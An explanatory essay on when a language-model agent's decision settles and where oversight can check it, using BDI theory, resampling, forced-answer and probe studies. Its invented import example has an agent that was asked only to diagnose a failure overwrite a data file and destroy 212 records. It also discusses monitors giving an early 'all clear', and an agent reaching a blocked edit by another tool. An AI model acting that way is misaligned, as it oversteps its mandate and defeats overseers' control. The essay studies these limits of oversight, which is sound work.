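# Where an AI agent's decision happens, and where oversight can check it

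## What a decision point is and why oversight relies on one

An AI agent is a model that takes actions through tools or motors, observes the results and continues. Overseeing one means finding out what it is about to do in time to stop it. People usually picture this happening at a decision point, the moment when the agent settles on a course of action and a person or monitoring program can inspect the choice and refuse it. Programmers wrote such a moment into the code of some earlier agents, but agents that run on trained neural networks don't have one built in.

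Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find out why the nightly import of customer records fails, but doesn't ask for a repair. The agent opens the error log, which points to a row that the import script cannot parse. It writes a note to itself that the data file contains malformed rows and that removing them would confirm the cause. Then it issues a command that removes every row that fails to parse and overwrites the original file. The import now runs and the agent reports the cause correctly, but 212 customer records are lost because nobody kept another copy.

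The developer would have refused, given the chance, but it is less clear whether that chance came at the request, the note, the command, or some point in between that left no visible sign.

### How a language model acts

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its input is the prefix: everything the agent has read, written and done up to a given point, laid out as one long sequence. In a single forward pass the network turns the prefix into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

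p(v | prefix) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ_u exp(z_u / T)

Here z_v is the score of token v, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T, the temperature, sets how much probability goes to tokens other than the highest-scoring one. Software around the network draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the prefix and runs the network again. The weights stay fixed throughout. Only the longer prefix and some of the network's internal values (its activations) carry over from one token to the next, and the software keeps those values to avoid computing them twice.

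Much of an agent's output is a reasoning trace, text that the model writes for itself before it answers or acts. Actions also start as text. A tool call is structured text that names an operation and its arguments, and it has no effect until other software reads it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) calls that software the harness. In this account, the model only proposes an action, the harness allows or holds it, and the change happens in the environment. The harness then appends the result to the prefix as an observation, and the next forward pass includes it in its input. The loop repeats until a stopping condition is met.

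*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same distinction between a learned core that emits symbols and an engineered runtime that executes them. Permissions, retry rules and stopping rules belong to the runtime, and the model has access to them only if the runtime writes them into the prefix. The same model can therefore behave quite differently in different harnesses. If the harness in the import case had provided the data file as read-only, the same command would have returned an error message and no data would have been lost. The model and harness together caused the overwrite, so a search for the decision inside the model alone would miss the harness's part in it.

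A policy is a rule that turns the history so far into probabilities over the next action. For example, a network that controls a game character takes in the recent screen or game state and outputs a probability for each possible move. A robot's network takes in camera images and joint positions and outputs movements, sometimes one at a time and sometimes in short batches. These networks repeat the cycle many times a second. Many write no reasoning trace, and their actions go to the game or the motors without first being written as text that anyone could read.

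### Programs that do have a decision point

Belief-desire-intention agents, which researchers developed in the 1980s and 1990s, used a different design. It drew on the philosopher Michael Bratman's argument that an intention is more than a strong desire. Someone who intends to go to a meeting has stopped weighing whether to go and has started working out how to get there. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned this idea into a design for machines with limited time to reason. The design keeps the recipes an agent knows in a plan library and the plans it has adopted in a separate store. A filter discards new options that conflict with an adopted plan, unless an option triggers an override, in which case the agent weighs that option against the plan.

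*BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) describes a program in which the decision happens at an identifiable step. On each cycle, the interpreter reads a queue of events, generates options, selects some of them by deliberation, and adds those to the intention structure. It then executes an intended action if one is due, collects new events, and deletes intentions that have succeeded or become impossible. "Belief", "desire" and "intention" are the names of data structures here, and the agent adopts an intention in a single line of the loop. Before that line runs, the agent has no intention of cleaning the data file. Once it has run, the intention is an entry that other code can look up, and a programmer can attach a check between those two points. *Reactive Reasoning and Planning* (Georgeff and Lansky, 1987) had already made the general point, in discussing a mobile robot, that representing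 such attitudes explicitly lets the system manipulate them and reason about them.

Adopting a plan would matter little if the agent could abandon it a moment later, so these designs also specify how long an intention lasts. Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is choice with commitment* defines commitment by when an agent may drop a goal. As restated in Creel, Menzel and Ioerger's *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (2007), an agent with a persistent goal p has chosen that p be true later and believes that p is false now. It must keep the goal until it believes that p has come true or never will.

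Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, made the dropping rule adjustable. Their axiom for a *blindly committed* agent is:

INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) → inevitable [ INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U BEL(φ) ]

The symbol ◇ means "eventually", "inevitable" means "on every possible future path", and U means "until". An agent that intends φ therefore keeps the intention until it believes φ is true. A *single-minded* agent also drops the intention once it no longer believes that any path leads to φ, so its release condition is BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ), where "optional" means "on at least one path". An *open-minded* agent keeps the intention only while φ remains among its goals, so its release condition is BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ).

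These conditions determine which interventions will work. Suppose the import agent ran on such a program and intended to get the import running. A blindly committed agent would keep that intention even if the developer locked the data file, and it might find another way to act on it. A single-minded agent would give up once it believed no route was left. With an open-minded agent, the developer could simply withdraw the goal.

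Rao and Georgeff describe an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport with live radar data. Its scheduling agent computed an arrival sequence and kept to it until it believed that all the aircraft had landed in that order, or no longer believed that the next one could meet its assigned time. A shift in the wind did not by itself make the agent recalculate, although classical decision theory would have called for it. How much an agent gains by keeping to its plan depends on the setting. *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution* (2011) cites a 1991 experiment by Kinny and Georgeff in which "bold" agents that never reconsidered outperformed "cautious" ones in more static domains, and reports that the more cautious design did better in its own test in a highly dynamic domain.

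Even in this architecture, a check at adoption has limits. Bratman and colleagues wanted plans to be partial, so an agent may settle on buying a book and leave open which shop to visit and which card to use. Someone who approves the plan "diagnose the import failure" has not yet seen how the agent will do it. The agent must later adopt those means through the same step, so the check can run again, but this causes more interruptions. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, separates reconsideration, which reopens a settled question, from revision, which repairs the rest of the plan if the answer changes. Changes of mind are also visible in this architecture, because a designer can locate both processes.

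Rao and Georgeff did not think that rational agency required this machinery. They wrote that a system specified in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions need not contain a separate data structure for each. They included the structures to help the system communicate with people or other software, and because they expected them to make the system easier to build and verify. The decision point was therefore an engineering choice, one that people who train a network on text or on game scores have not made.

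### What a learned policy stores instead

The import agent's weights encode a rule for the next step, with no entry for this data file or task. The harness produces a course of action by applying that rule a few thousand times to a growing prefix.

Agents write plans down, and many harnesses give them a to-do list. Such a list resembles an intention structure and is useful to a reader, but it constrains the agent less. It is more text in the prefix, which makes some continuations likelier than others. No code forces the model to carry out an item, or to add an item before acting on it. In the import case, "confirm the cause" could have stayed on the list throughout without any mention of overwriting.

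The activations may also contain information about actions that the agent has not yet written. Experiments have to establish whether they do, since training does not designate a place in the network for plans. An observer must therefore infer whether a learned policy is committed to a goal, whereas in the 1995 interpreter an observer could look this up. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) infers commitment for agents modelled as Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. It treats an agent as committed to a goal when a computed measure of intention stays high from some point onward and falls substantially only once the agent believes the goal is achieved or out of reach.

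### Whether each token is a choice

One objection is that a language model already has more decision points than oversight can use. It makes thousands of definite choices, one each time it samples a token, and each has an exact time and a recorded result.

The draws are real events, but very few of them can matter much to any one outcome. Let q(h) be the probability that an agent continuing from prefix h will at some point overwrite the file. The value before a token is the average of the values after each token that could follow, weighted by their probabilities:

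q(h) = Σ_v p(v | h) · q(h + v)

A token decides something only to the extent that it changes q. The same averaging holds when a tool returns an observation. The successive changes in q are therefore uncorrelated, and their squares add up, on average over many runs, to q₀(1 − q₀), where q₀ is the value of q at the start. If the chance of an overwrite was 3 percent when the developer sent the request, this average total is about 0.029. Each step that moves q by ten percentage points or more adds at least 0.01 to the total for its run, so a run contains fewer than three such steps on average, regardless of its length.

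Nothing marks decision points, and the probabilities of the next token are not a reliable guide to them. A model may be evenly split between "check" and "inspect" and do the same thing after either. Elsewhere it may give "remove" a probability of 95 percent and "copy" 5 percent, when the records survive only if "copy" is drawn. To tell these situations apart, an overseer has to know what would have happened if the software had drawn the other token. Researchers estimate this by running many continuations from the same prefix. This is one of several ways to locate a commitment point, the earliest point after which the agent's preferred action no longer changes if the agent is left alone.

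Some runs contain no large step. The value of q can climb to 1 through hundreds of small ones, and then no single token can be called the decision. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely token. Apart from numerical noise, every token then follows from the prefix, and q changes only when the environment returns something unforeseen. The agent can still destroy the file, so its decision to do so can't consist of randomly sampling a token.

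Tool calls are a better candidate. They are few and have clear boundaries. As Zhu and Cai point out, a typed call also names its operation and arguments, so the receiving service can check them before anything runs. This is why developers put gates there, which hold an action back until someone approves or rejects it. But a tool call marks the moment when an action becomes a request. The agent may have settled on its course long before then, and that course may run through several calls that each look harmless.

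### Three tests for a checkpoint

A checkpoint is any place where an overseer can inspect what an agent is doing and stop or change it. It does its job when the overseer can *read* the coming action there, when an intervention there would *change* what the agent does, and when it is still possible to *prevent* the action's effect. A belief-desire-intention program can satisfy all three at the adoption of a plan, provided the plan is specific enough. In the import case they come apart:

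| Moment | Read the action? | Change the course? | Prevent the effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer sends the request | No; an overwrite is one remote possibility among many | Probably, with a sentence that forbids edits | Yes |
| The log comes back with the parse error | Not from the text | Unknown without an experiment | Yes |
| The trace mentions removing the rows | In part; it does not say whether to work on a copy | Possibly | Yes |
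| The command is complete but has not run | Yes, down to the file name | This command, yes; the course behind it, perhaps not | Yes |
| The command has run | Yes | Too late for this action | Only with a backup |

As a run goes on, the agent's action gets easier to read, but its course may get harder to change. The trace is the earliest place where a human reader would notice anything, but it is imperfect. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* notes that written reasoning can be a plausible story produced after the fact. The complete command gives the overseer the best possible text to judge. Refusing it keeps the file intact for the moment, but the prefix still contains the note that removing the rows would confirm the cause, so the next forward pass may well lead to the same edit through a different tool. Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.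 One way the button can fail is that it works each time someone presses it, but the agent makes the same edit by a route where nobody presses it.

The last column gives each action's effect point, the moment when its outside effect can no longer be undone. The harness and the environment determine when that moment comes, and the model has almost no influence on it. If the harness had saved a snapshot of the data file before each command, the developer could have read the final report, noticed the 212 missing rows and restored them the next morning. A robot arm that knocks a glass off a table allows no such delay. The arm may move within a fraction of a second of the network's output, with no text in between for anyone to read.

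## Ways to measure when an outcome is settled

The log of the import run cannot show when it became settled that the agent would overwrite the file, so finding out takes an experiment. Researchers let a model continue many times from the same point, cut its reasoning short and make it answer, compute the probability of particular answer phrases, or use a small trained classifier to read its activations. These methods measure different things, so they can identify quite different points in the same run as the moment the outcome was settled.

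### Resampling from each token

Resampling means going back to a point in a finished run, letting the model continue from there many times, and counting how often each outcome occurs. Repeating this at every token gives a curve for each outcome. In the import case, the curve would be q, the chance of an overwrite. If the outcome is success at the whole task, the same calculation gives the prefix value.

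Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, used resampling to look for single tokens that change an outcome. They started from the premise that a model's confidence in its final answer is a poor guide to how uncertain it was earlier, because the preceding text has largely determined the answer by the time the model writes it. They suspected that much of the uncertainty came from a few "forking tokens", where choosing one likely word over another leads to a different ending.

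They began with a single response from GPT-3.5, the base path. At each position t they took the tokens to which the model gave a probability of at least 5 percent, up to ten of them, appended each one to the text so far, and sampled 30 continuations. A second model extracted the final answer from every continuation. The distribution of answers at position t is then a weighted average:

o_t = Σ_w p(w | x_<t) · o_t,w

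Here x_<t is the text before position t, and o_t,w is the distribution of final answers when the next token is w. To find sudden changes, the researchers measured how far o_t had moved from its starting value and fitted straight lines to that distance. They then tested whether a fit with at least one break was clearly better than a fit with none.

On seven tasks, with a few dozen questions in each, the share of responses with a break ranged from zero, in a puzzle about flipped coins, to 63 percent, in a task of joining the last letters of names. One question asked about an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely ending until token 34, where the model wrote "Mia". From then on the continuations converged on Mia Sara, who was born in a different year. Other forks looked trivial. In one word problem, the most likely answer switched between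 $3,528 and $504 depending on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by", a difference that a person reading along would have no reason to check.

They also estimated how likely the model was to finish a response without drawing any token that would greatly shift the answers. Task averages ranged from only 13 to 33 percent. Most such tokens are individually unlikely, but the model has many chances to draw one in a long response.

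The analysis takes a lot of compute, about a million tokens for each response. With only 30 continuations, an estimated probability near one half has a standard error of about nine percentage points, so two neighbouring estimates can easily differ by ten points even when the underlying probability is the same.

*Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) examined how much of this jitter is real. An AI agent called Silico carried out the research and wrote the first draft under human direction. The study used two open-weight models with 8 billion parameters each, 100 multiple-choice questions, and 200 continuations per candidate token, or 1,000 for two of the questions. As the number of samples S grew, the curves became smooth except for a few sharp breaks. The disagreement between repeated estimates shrank almost exactly in proportion to 1/√S, as it would from sampling noise alone.

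The 2024 study described text generation in GPT-3.5 as much more chaotic than its confident final answers suggest. The newer study still finds the forks but attributes most of the small movements between them to having too few samples. It used smaller models and short multiple-choice reasoning, so it does not directly retest the 2024 curves.

Smooth curves also take fewer samples to estimate. *Forking Fast* describes a statistical model that first locates the breaks and then pools the counts from neighbouring positions between them. With 30 continuations per token, for the language model resampled at every token, this was as accurate as using about seven times as many raw samples. At the largest forks, where an overseer would most want to use fewer samples, the smoothed estimate was slightly worse than the raw one. Resampling at intervals of 16 tokens or more largely missed the forks.

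Resampling measures how runs from a prefix tend to end, which depends partly on reasoning the model has yet to do. Even with unlimited samples, a nearly certain outcome is therefore weak evidence that the model has already worked it out. For example, if a competent model is asked for 17 × 24 and resampled from the bare question, nearly every continuation will end at 408, although the model hadn't multiplied anything at that point. Resampling is also harder with agents, because each continuation needs its own copy of the environment as it was at the prefix. Otherwise the experiment could delete real records.

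### Replaying a greedy run

Resampling is informative only if the continuations can differ, and at temperature zero (greedy decoding) they cannot. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *When Does a Language Model Commit?* that replaying such a run gives no evidence of when the model's preference formed.

In a greedy run, the model always picks its highest-ranked next token. Restarting the run from any point in its output gives the model the same input it had the first time, so it picks the same next token, and so on to the end. Every restart therefore reaches the original answer, even if the model's preferences changed along the way.

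If a researcher replayed the import run this way, with the same tool results, every prefix would lead to the overwrite, even the developer's request on its own. This wouldn't show that the agent had decided before it opened the log, because an agent that leaned towards working on a copy until the last sentence before the command would produce the same result. The 2024 forking study also started from greedy responses, but it avoided this problem by substituting other likely tokens and sampling what followed.

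### Forcing an answer

Interrupting the model takes much less compute. The experimenter cuts off the reasoning after some sentence, adds the end-of-reasoning marker and the opening words of an answer, and has the model complete the answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026), which adapts a 2023 method by Lanham and colleagues, does this after every reasoning step. This produces a series of forced answers A_0, A_1, …, A_n, where A_0 is the answer with no reasoning. If there are only a few possible answers and each is one token long, a single forward pass gives a probability for each.

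*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that an answer forced before any reasoning matched the model's most common freely reasoned answer on 67 percent of forecasting questions, at between a fiftieth and a seventieth of the cost. On the remaining third, using the forced answer to predict the reasoned one would have given the wrong result.

Some of that mismatch may come from forcing the answer. In *The Detection-Extraction Gap*, Wang and Zhu (2026) compared the two methods on the same prefixes. They cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning on 500 mathematics problems after the first tenth. On 70 percent of the problems, at least six of eight free continuations reached the correct answer, while forcing an answer from the same prefixes gave the correct one on 34 percent. For the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, all eight continuations reached −50, but the forced answer was 50.

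Wang and Zhu conclude that the model has the answer before it can output it when forced, because the appended words shift it away from what it would otherwise have written. They show that the accuracy gap between free and forced answers is at most the total variation distance between the two answer distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any set of answers. The gap is therefore a lower bound on how much the forcing changed the distribution of answers.

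Part of the gap has a simpler explanation, which is that only the eight continuations had room to finish the calculation. Both explanations predict Wang and Zhu's next finding, that the gap shrinks from 54 points after a tenth of the reasoning to under 5 after seven tenths. Two other results do point to forcing as a cause. The gap ranged from 39 to 94 points across five wordings of the appended text, and the forced answer to the sum still lacked its minus sign after 80 percent of the reasoning.

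For an agent, the distortion could be worse. At many points, the model would next open another file or ask a question. A forced choice between deleting and copying removes those options, so the experimenter records a preference the model might never have acted on.

### Scoring fixed answer phrases

Zhang and colleagues avoid generating an answer at all. They write down the phrases that would count as "yes" and those that would count as "no", and compute the exact probability that the model would produce each phrase next. The probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. With Y and N as the two sets of phrases and h as the prefix, the score is a log-odds:

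δ(h) = log Σ_(y in Y) p(y | h) − log Σ_(y in N) p(y | h)

A score of zero means "yes" and "no" are equally likely. A score of 2 means "yes" has a probability of about 0.88, if those are the only two options.

The experiment used the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct and tasks designed to delay the verdict. In the basic version, the model had to say whether the sum of four numbers is even. It filled in a five-line template with two partial sums, the total, the word "even" or "odd", and a verdict of yes or no. The researchers computed δ at every token before the verdict, then found the first position where δ had an absolute value of at least 2 and the leading answer matched the model's eventual verdict and never changed again. The lead is the distance from that position to the verdict. Three variants changed the wording of the prompt, the words for the verdict, or the task itself, which became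 a comparison of two sums. The researchers also repeated the experiment with stricter control over the response format.

| Version of the task | Mean position of the verdict (tokens) | Mean lead (tokens) | Mean lead in the stricter repeat (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd | 43.1 | 17.4 | 3.5 |
| Reworded prompt | 53.8 | 19.7 | 4.7 |
| Different verdict words | 41.3 | 17.2 | 4.2 |
| Comparison of two sums | 36.6 | 31.1 | 13.7 |

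The lead was positive in every version, and three other models also showed one. But the main results make it look longer than it typically was, because a few long leads raise the averages. In the basic version, the median was 10 tokens and the mean was 17.4. The stricter repeat shortened the leads to between 3.5 and 13.7 tokens. In the basic template, the model writes "even" or "odd" on the line just before the verdict, so a lead of three or four tokens could mean little more than that the model had already written the answer in another form.

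In the comparison task, the model got 10 of 64 questions wrong. In 8 of those runs, the score δ also settled on the wrong answer, a mean of 18.6 tokens before the model wrote it. So δ tracks what the model is about to answer, whether or not that answer is correct, which is what an overseer needs in order to know what an agent will do.

The method depends on the list of phrases. When Zhang and colleagues scored the bare word instead of the full verdict line, the two scores were almost perfectly correlated, but in the reworded version their leading answers differed at 11 percent of the positions. A log-odds also ignores the total probability of the listed phrases. If the model would write "yes" next with a probability of 0.0009 and "no" with 0.0001, the score implies 90 percent for "yes" even though the model would almost certainly write something else. The list is easy to draw up for a yes-or-no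 verdict, but an agent can destroy a file through dozens of different commands, and a score over a fixed list would miss any the researcher left out.

### Reading activations with a probe

A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to predict some property from a model's activations. It uses little enough compute to run at every token, and it doesn't interrupt the model. But training it requires labels. For a probe that detects commitment, the labels usually come from one of the other measures, so they include that measure's errors.

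Zhang and colleagues trained linear regressions to predict δ from the activations at the latest token. Predicted and true scores correlated at about 0.95 when the training and test runs came from the same version of the task. The correlation fell to between 0.38 and 0.44 on the reworded prompt when the regression wasn't trained on it. Training on several versions together restored it to above 0.9. The information was therefore present in each version, but the network encoded it somewhat differently when the wording changed. This limits the method's use for oversight, because an overseer can't train on every wording an agent will meet.

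Another approach is to have a second language model, called an "activation oracle", answer questions about the activations in plain words. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, applied one to Qwen3-8B. The test question was whether to walk or drive to wash a car, and Qwen nearly always answered, wrongly, that one should walk. The oracle passed 11 of 16 control cases when Jo gave it the two options, but only 2 of 16 when Jo asked an open-ended question about what Qwen was going to answer, using the same activations at the same positions. A failed reading may therefore result only from a badly worded question.

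### Three definitions applied to one trace

A curve of probabilities still doesn't name a moment, so researchers need a rule for picking one. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied an agent that moves through a small grid, and forced a choice among its four possible moves at up to 80 points in each piece of reasoning. If π_k(a) is the forced probability of action a at prefix k, the preferred action is â_k = argmax_a π_k(a). Commitment is the earliest prefix after which the preferred action never changes:

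k* = min { k : â_j = â_k for all j ≥ k }

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, forced answers to mathematics, logic and science questions after each sentence. They take p_i to be the model's confidence in its leading answer after sentence i, and place the boundary at the sentence with the largest rise in confidence:

i* = argmax_i ( p_i − p_(i−1) )

Zhang and colleagues' rule, in the same notation, is

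t* = min { t : a_t = a_final, |δ_t| ≥ 2, and a_s = a_final for all s from t until the answer appears }

where a_t is the leading answer at position t and a_final is the answer the model eventually gives.

Suppose the import agent writes ten sentences, then issues a command that either deletes the bad rows from the original file or works on a copy. A researcher makes the agent choose between the two before the first sentence and after each one. For simplicity, all three rules use the probabilities from these forced choices, although Zhang and colleagues would compute theirs from phrases at every token.

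| After sentence | Probability of "delete" | Confidence in the leading option | Change in confidence | Log-odds of "delete" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.55 | +0.05 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.60 | +0.05 | −0.41 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.62 | +0.02 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.58 | −0.04 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.85 | 0.85 | +0.27 | 1.73 |
| 7 | 0.90 | 0.90 | +0.05 | 2.20 |
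| 8 | 0.97 | 0.97 | +0.07 | 3.48 |
| 9 | 0.98 | 0.98 | +0.01 | 3.89 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.99 | +0.01 | 4.60 |

Okcu and colleagues' rule puts the settling point at sentence 4, because "copy" leads after sentence 3 and "delete" leads from sentence 4 to the end. Scalena and colleagues' rule puts the boundary at sentence 6, where confidence rises the most, by 0.27. Zhang and colleagues' rule gives sentence 7, where the log-odds pass 2.

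These rules measure different things, so none of them gives the one true date. Sentence 4 is where deletion last overtook copying as the more likely action, though only barely. Sentence 6 is the best candidate for what moved the model toward deletion, so a researcher who wanted to know why the agent chose it would read that sentence first. Sentence 7 is where the preference for deletion became both strong and lasting. If one study reports that models commit after 40 percent of their reasoning and another reports 70 percent, the difference may come entirely from the rules they used.

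Two of the rules also identify a point of commitment in any series of readings, even a random one. If a coin toss decided the leading option after each of the ten sentences, the last change would come on average about two sentences from the end, and Okcu and colleagues' rule would call it commitment. Likewise, any uneven series of increases has a largest one, so Scalena and colleagues also report how far the largest increase exceeds the second largest. For the rule based on the last change, the informative measure is how long the leading option then stays the same.

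A definition can also require the answer to be correct. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) defines commitment as the earliest point from which every later forced answer is right. A model that settles on a wrong answer therefore never commits. The study found that commitment was concentrated near the end of the reasoning, even though the models could often answer correctly straight from the prompt. The models frequently switched from an early correct answer to a wrong one before returning to the correct one.

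### Stable, readable and changeable

All three rules are meant to find the point at which a preference becomes stable if nobody interferes. An overseer also needs to know whether anyone outside can read the preference and whether anyone can still change it, and stability doesn't establish either.

A stable preference can be hard to predict from a model's activations, as when the regression was applied to an unfamiliar wording. Even a preference that is easy to predict can be hard to change by editing those activations. Zhang and colleagues could predict δ very well, so they tried to control it by adding a vector to the activations in the direction their regression associated with one answer. At the strongest setting, the score moved in the intended direction in 68 percent of cases, but by only 0.12 on average, compared with a typical distance of 2.58 from the tipping point. The leading answer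 flipped in 1.6 percent of cases, and in a small test none of the model's written answers changed.

Inserting text can change a model's choice even when changing its activations fails to. In Okcu and colleagues' grid world, one inserted sentence in favour of the runner-up usually changed the forced choice, even when the model already gave its eventual move a probability above 0.95. So a developer who stepped in after sentence 7 and told the import agent to work on a copy might well succeed, although all three rules would already count the agent as committed. The commitment point is therefore not a deadline for stepping in, but it may affect how hard stepping in is. Zur, Bigelow and colleagues, in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, found that steering a model through its activations was easiest where the model was still uncertain about the outcome.

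The opposite combination is more dangerous, because the harness can run a command that does permanent damage while the agent's preference is still shifting.

### Why these dates cannot serve as a live rule

All three formulas depend on text that doesn't exist yet while the agent is working. Okcu and colleagues' condition covers all later prefixes, Scalena and colleagues' maximum runs over the whole trace, and Zhang and colleagues' rule includes the final answer. In probability theory, a *stopping time* is a moment an observer can recognise from the past alone. The last time a fluctuating quantity crosses a line is a standard example of a moment that is not a stopping time.

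Suppose the import agent writes an eleventh sentence, noting that the file has no backup, and the forced probability of "delete" drops to 0.30. Under Okcu and colleagues' rule, the agent now commits at sentence 11. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, it never commits, because the log-odds for its new preference are only 0.85. The formula based on the largest rise in confidence still gives sentence 6, where the agent moved towards an action it later abandoned. An overseer watching at sentence 10 would have seen a probability of 0.99 and no sign that it was about to drop.

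As a substitute, Zhang and colleagues tested a live rule that stopped as soon as the score reached an absolute value of 2 and the leading answer had been the same for three positions in a row. The rule stopped in every run, but in the three versions of the even-or-odd task, the answer leading when it stopped matched the model's eventual answer only 51 to 52 percent of the time, about chance. It had stopped almost at the first token, when the score already strongly favored one answer but the model had not yet added anything up. In the comparison task, where the leading answer changed less often, the match was 95 percent.

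Rules tuned on earlier runs did much better, with match rates of 90 to 100 percent on small sets of new runs. But each tuned rule could trigger only after a set fraction of the response, between 35 and 75 percent. That point is easy to locate in a five-line template, but nobody knows in advance how long an agent's run will be.

Stopping early can also cut off a needed correction in ordinary reasoning. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) shortened models' reasoning by steering them away from re-checking their work. Much of that checking was redundant. In a small model, when the forced answer was already right, a further check left it unchanged 97 percent of the time. But on competition problems, the steering lowered accuracy by 3 to 7 percentage points at every model size, because it did not distinguish necessary checks from redundant ones. Later reasoning can also unsettle a good answer. Wang and Zhu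 found that agreement among free continuations on the mathematics problems fell from 81 percent at the halfway point to 68 percent near the end.

A live monitor can instead estimate how likely the harmful action is from everything so far, and accept a known rate of error. High confidence lowers that rate but doesn't eliminate it. In the grid world, after the forced probability of the agent's eventual move had passed 0.9, that move still had a 9 percent chance of losing the lead at least once. Scalena and colleagues' probes, which run while the model reasons, fired too early in up to 21 percent of traces on unfamiliar tasks. Stopping early to save computing time occasionally produces a wrong answer, whereas a monitor meant to catch destructive commands could clear a run that later turns destructive. For the import agent, an "all clear" at sentence 3, when it leaned towards a copy, would have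 come four sentences before the probability of deletion reached 0.90.

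## How a preference settles while a model reasons

In the invented trace of the import agent, the probability of deleting the rows hovered around one half for five sentences, then rose from 0.58 to 0.85 in a single sentence. If real agents settle this way, an overseer can look for the sentence where the preference shifts. But the preference might instead drift towards deletion over hundreds of tokens, in which case a check at any point along the way would find only a partial leaning. Experiments from 2026 support both patterns, and two that seem to contradict each other used the same model.

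### A jump in one sentence

The best evidence that a preference settles abruptly comes from Scalena and colleagues, who forced an answer after every sentence in reasoning traces from three open-weight models: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's gemma-4-26B. They used four benchmarks: MATH-500 and AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level multiple-choice science questions).

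In gpt-oss-20b's mathematics traces, confidence was usually close to its level either without any reasoning or after the whole trace, and rarely in between. In the median trace, the largest rise in confidence was 4.6 times the second largest. Some gap is expected between the largest of many rises and the next, but that alone doesn't explain one this large. Among twenty independent rises drawn from an exponential distribution, the largest would typically be about 1.3 times the second largest.

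The jump came 13 to 23 percent of the way through the trace in gemma-4-26B, depending on the benchmark, and 43 to 68 percent of the way through in gpt-oss-20b. After the jump, confidence stayed above the midpoint between its starting and final levels in every trace.

Scalena and colleagues tested whether the text before the jump matters more than the text after it. They altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME traces by up to 5 in either direction and made the model answer again. They either kept only the text up to the jump and altered numbers there, or kept the whole trace and altered only the numbers after the jump.

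| Share of numbers altered | Original answer survives, alterations before the jump | Original answer survives, alterations after the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier text clearly affects the answer more, but the comparison is uneven because the model keeps an intact copy of everything it needed to reach its answer when the later text is altered, and not when the earlier text is. Even with the earlier text intact, altering half of the later numbers changed the answer in 28 percent of runs. Given that result, Scalena and colleagues seem to go too far in calling the later reasoning "epiphenomenal", meaning that it has little or no effect on the answer. They also caution that forcing an answer can't show whether the later text has other uses, such as supporting a follow-up turn.

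Their choice of traces also matters. They dropped a trace if the model answered correctly without reasoning, or if the full reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. They also dropped traces in which two different answers began with the same token, because their confidence score could not distinguish them. They sampled gpt-oss-20b 16 times on each question, which produced 8,000 traces for MATH-500 alone, but they calculated the ratio of 4.6 from 3,119 traces.

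These filters remove traces in which a jump was unlikely, because the model already had the answer or because its confidence barely moved. They probably also remove most traces that end in a wrong answer. They don't create the jump themselves, since a trace in which confidence climbed from 0.3 to 0.9 in sixty equal steps would pass them without showing one. The finding is therefore that when reasoning changes a model's answer a lot, most of the change tends to come in one step. It doesn't tell us how often reasoning changes an answer that much, and the sample would have excluded an import agent that leaned heavily towards deletion from the start.

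Even in the remaining traces, the model usually had an answer before the jump. Of 4,366 MATH-500 traces from gpt-oss-20b, 89 percent contained at least one earlier forced answer that differed from the final one, and 35 percent contained four or more. In 41 percent of the traces, the model's confidence had passed the midpoint for at least one such answer. Many of these intermediate answers recurred when the model attempted the same problem again, so they look like real candidates and not just noise from the interruption.

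### A preference that sharpens gradually

Okcu and colleagues studied a grid-world agent that also ran on gpt-oss-20b. It had to collect a key, pass a locked door and reach a goal. At each step it received the whole grid as text and was told whether it held the key, but it had no record of its earlier moves. It then reasoned for a median of 1,480 tokens before choosing a move. The team forced it to choose a move at 98,310 points across 1,276 decisions.

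The average probability of the move the agent eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the final quarter. The most probable move changed 6.0 times on average before settling, and in the median decision it settled 49 percent of the way through. The chance that it would change by the next measured point fell steadily, from 13.3 percent in the first tenth of the reasoning to 1.9 percent in the last. Confidence took longer to settle, with the probability of the eventual move staying above 0.8 from a median of 65 percent of the way through.

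The 49 percent median varied with trace length, from 32 percent in the shortest quarter of traces to 60 percent in the longest. The model also favored moving right before it began reasoning. When it eventually moved right, it had assigned that move an average probability of 0.66 from the prompt alone, compared with 0.14 for up or down when it eventually chose those. Decisions to move right settled earliest, at a median of 39 percent, and decisions to move down settled latest, at 61 percent. Some early commitment is therefore an initial bias that the reasoning didn't change.

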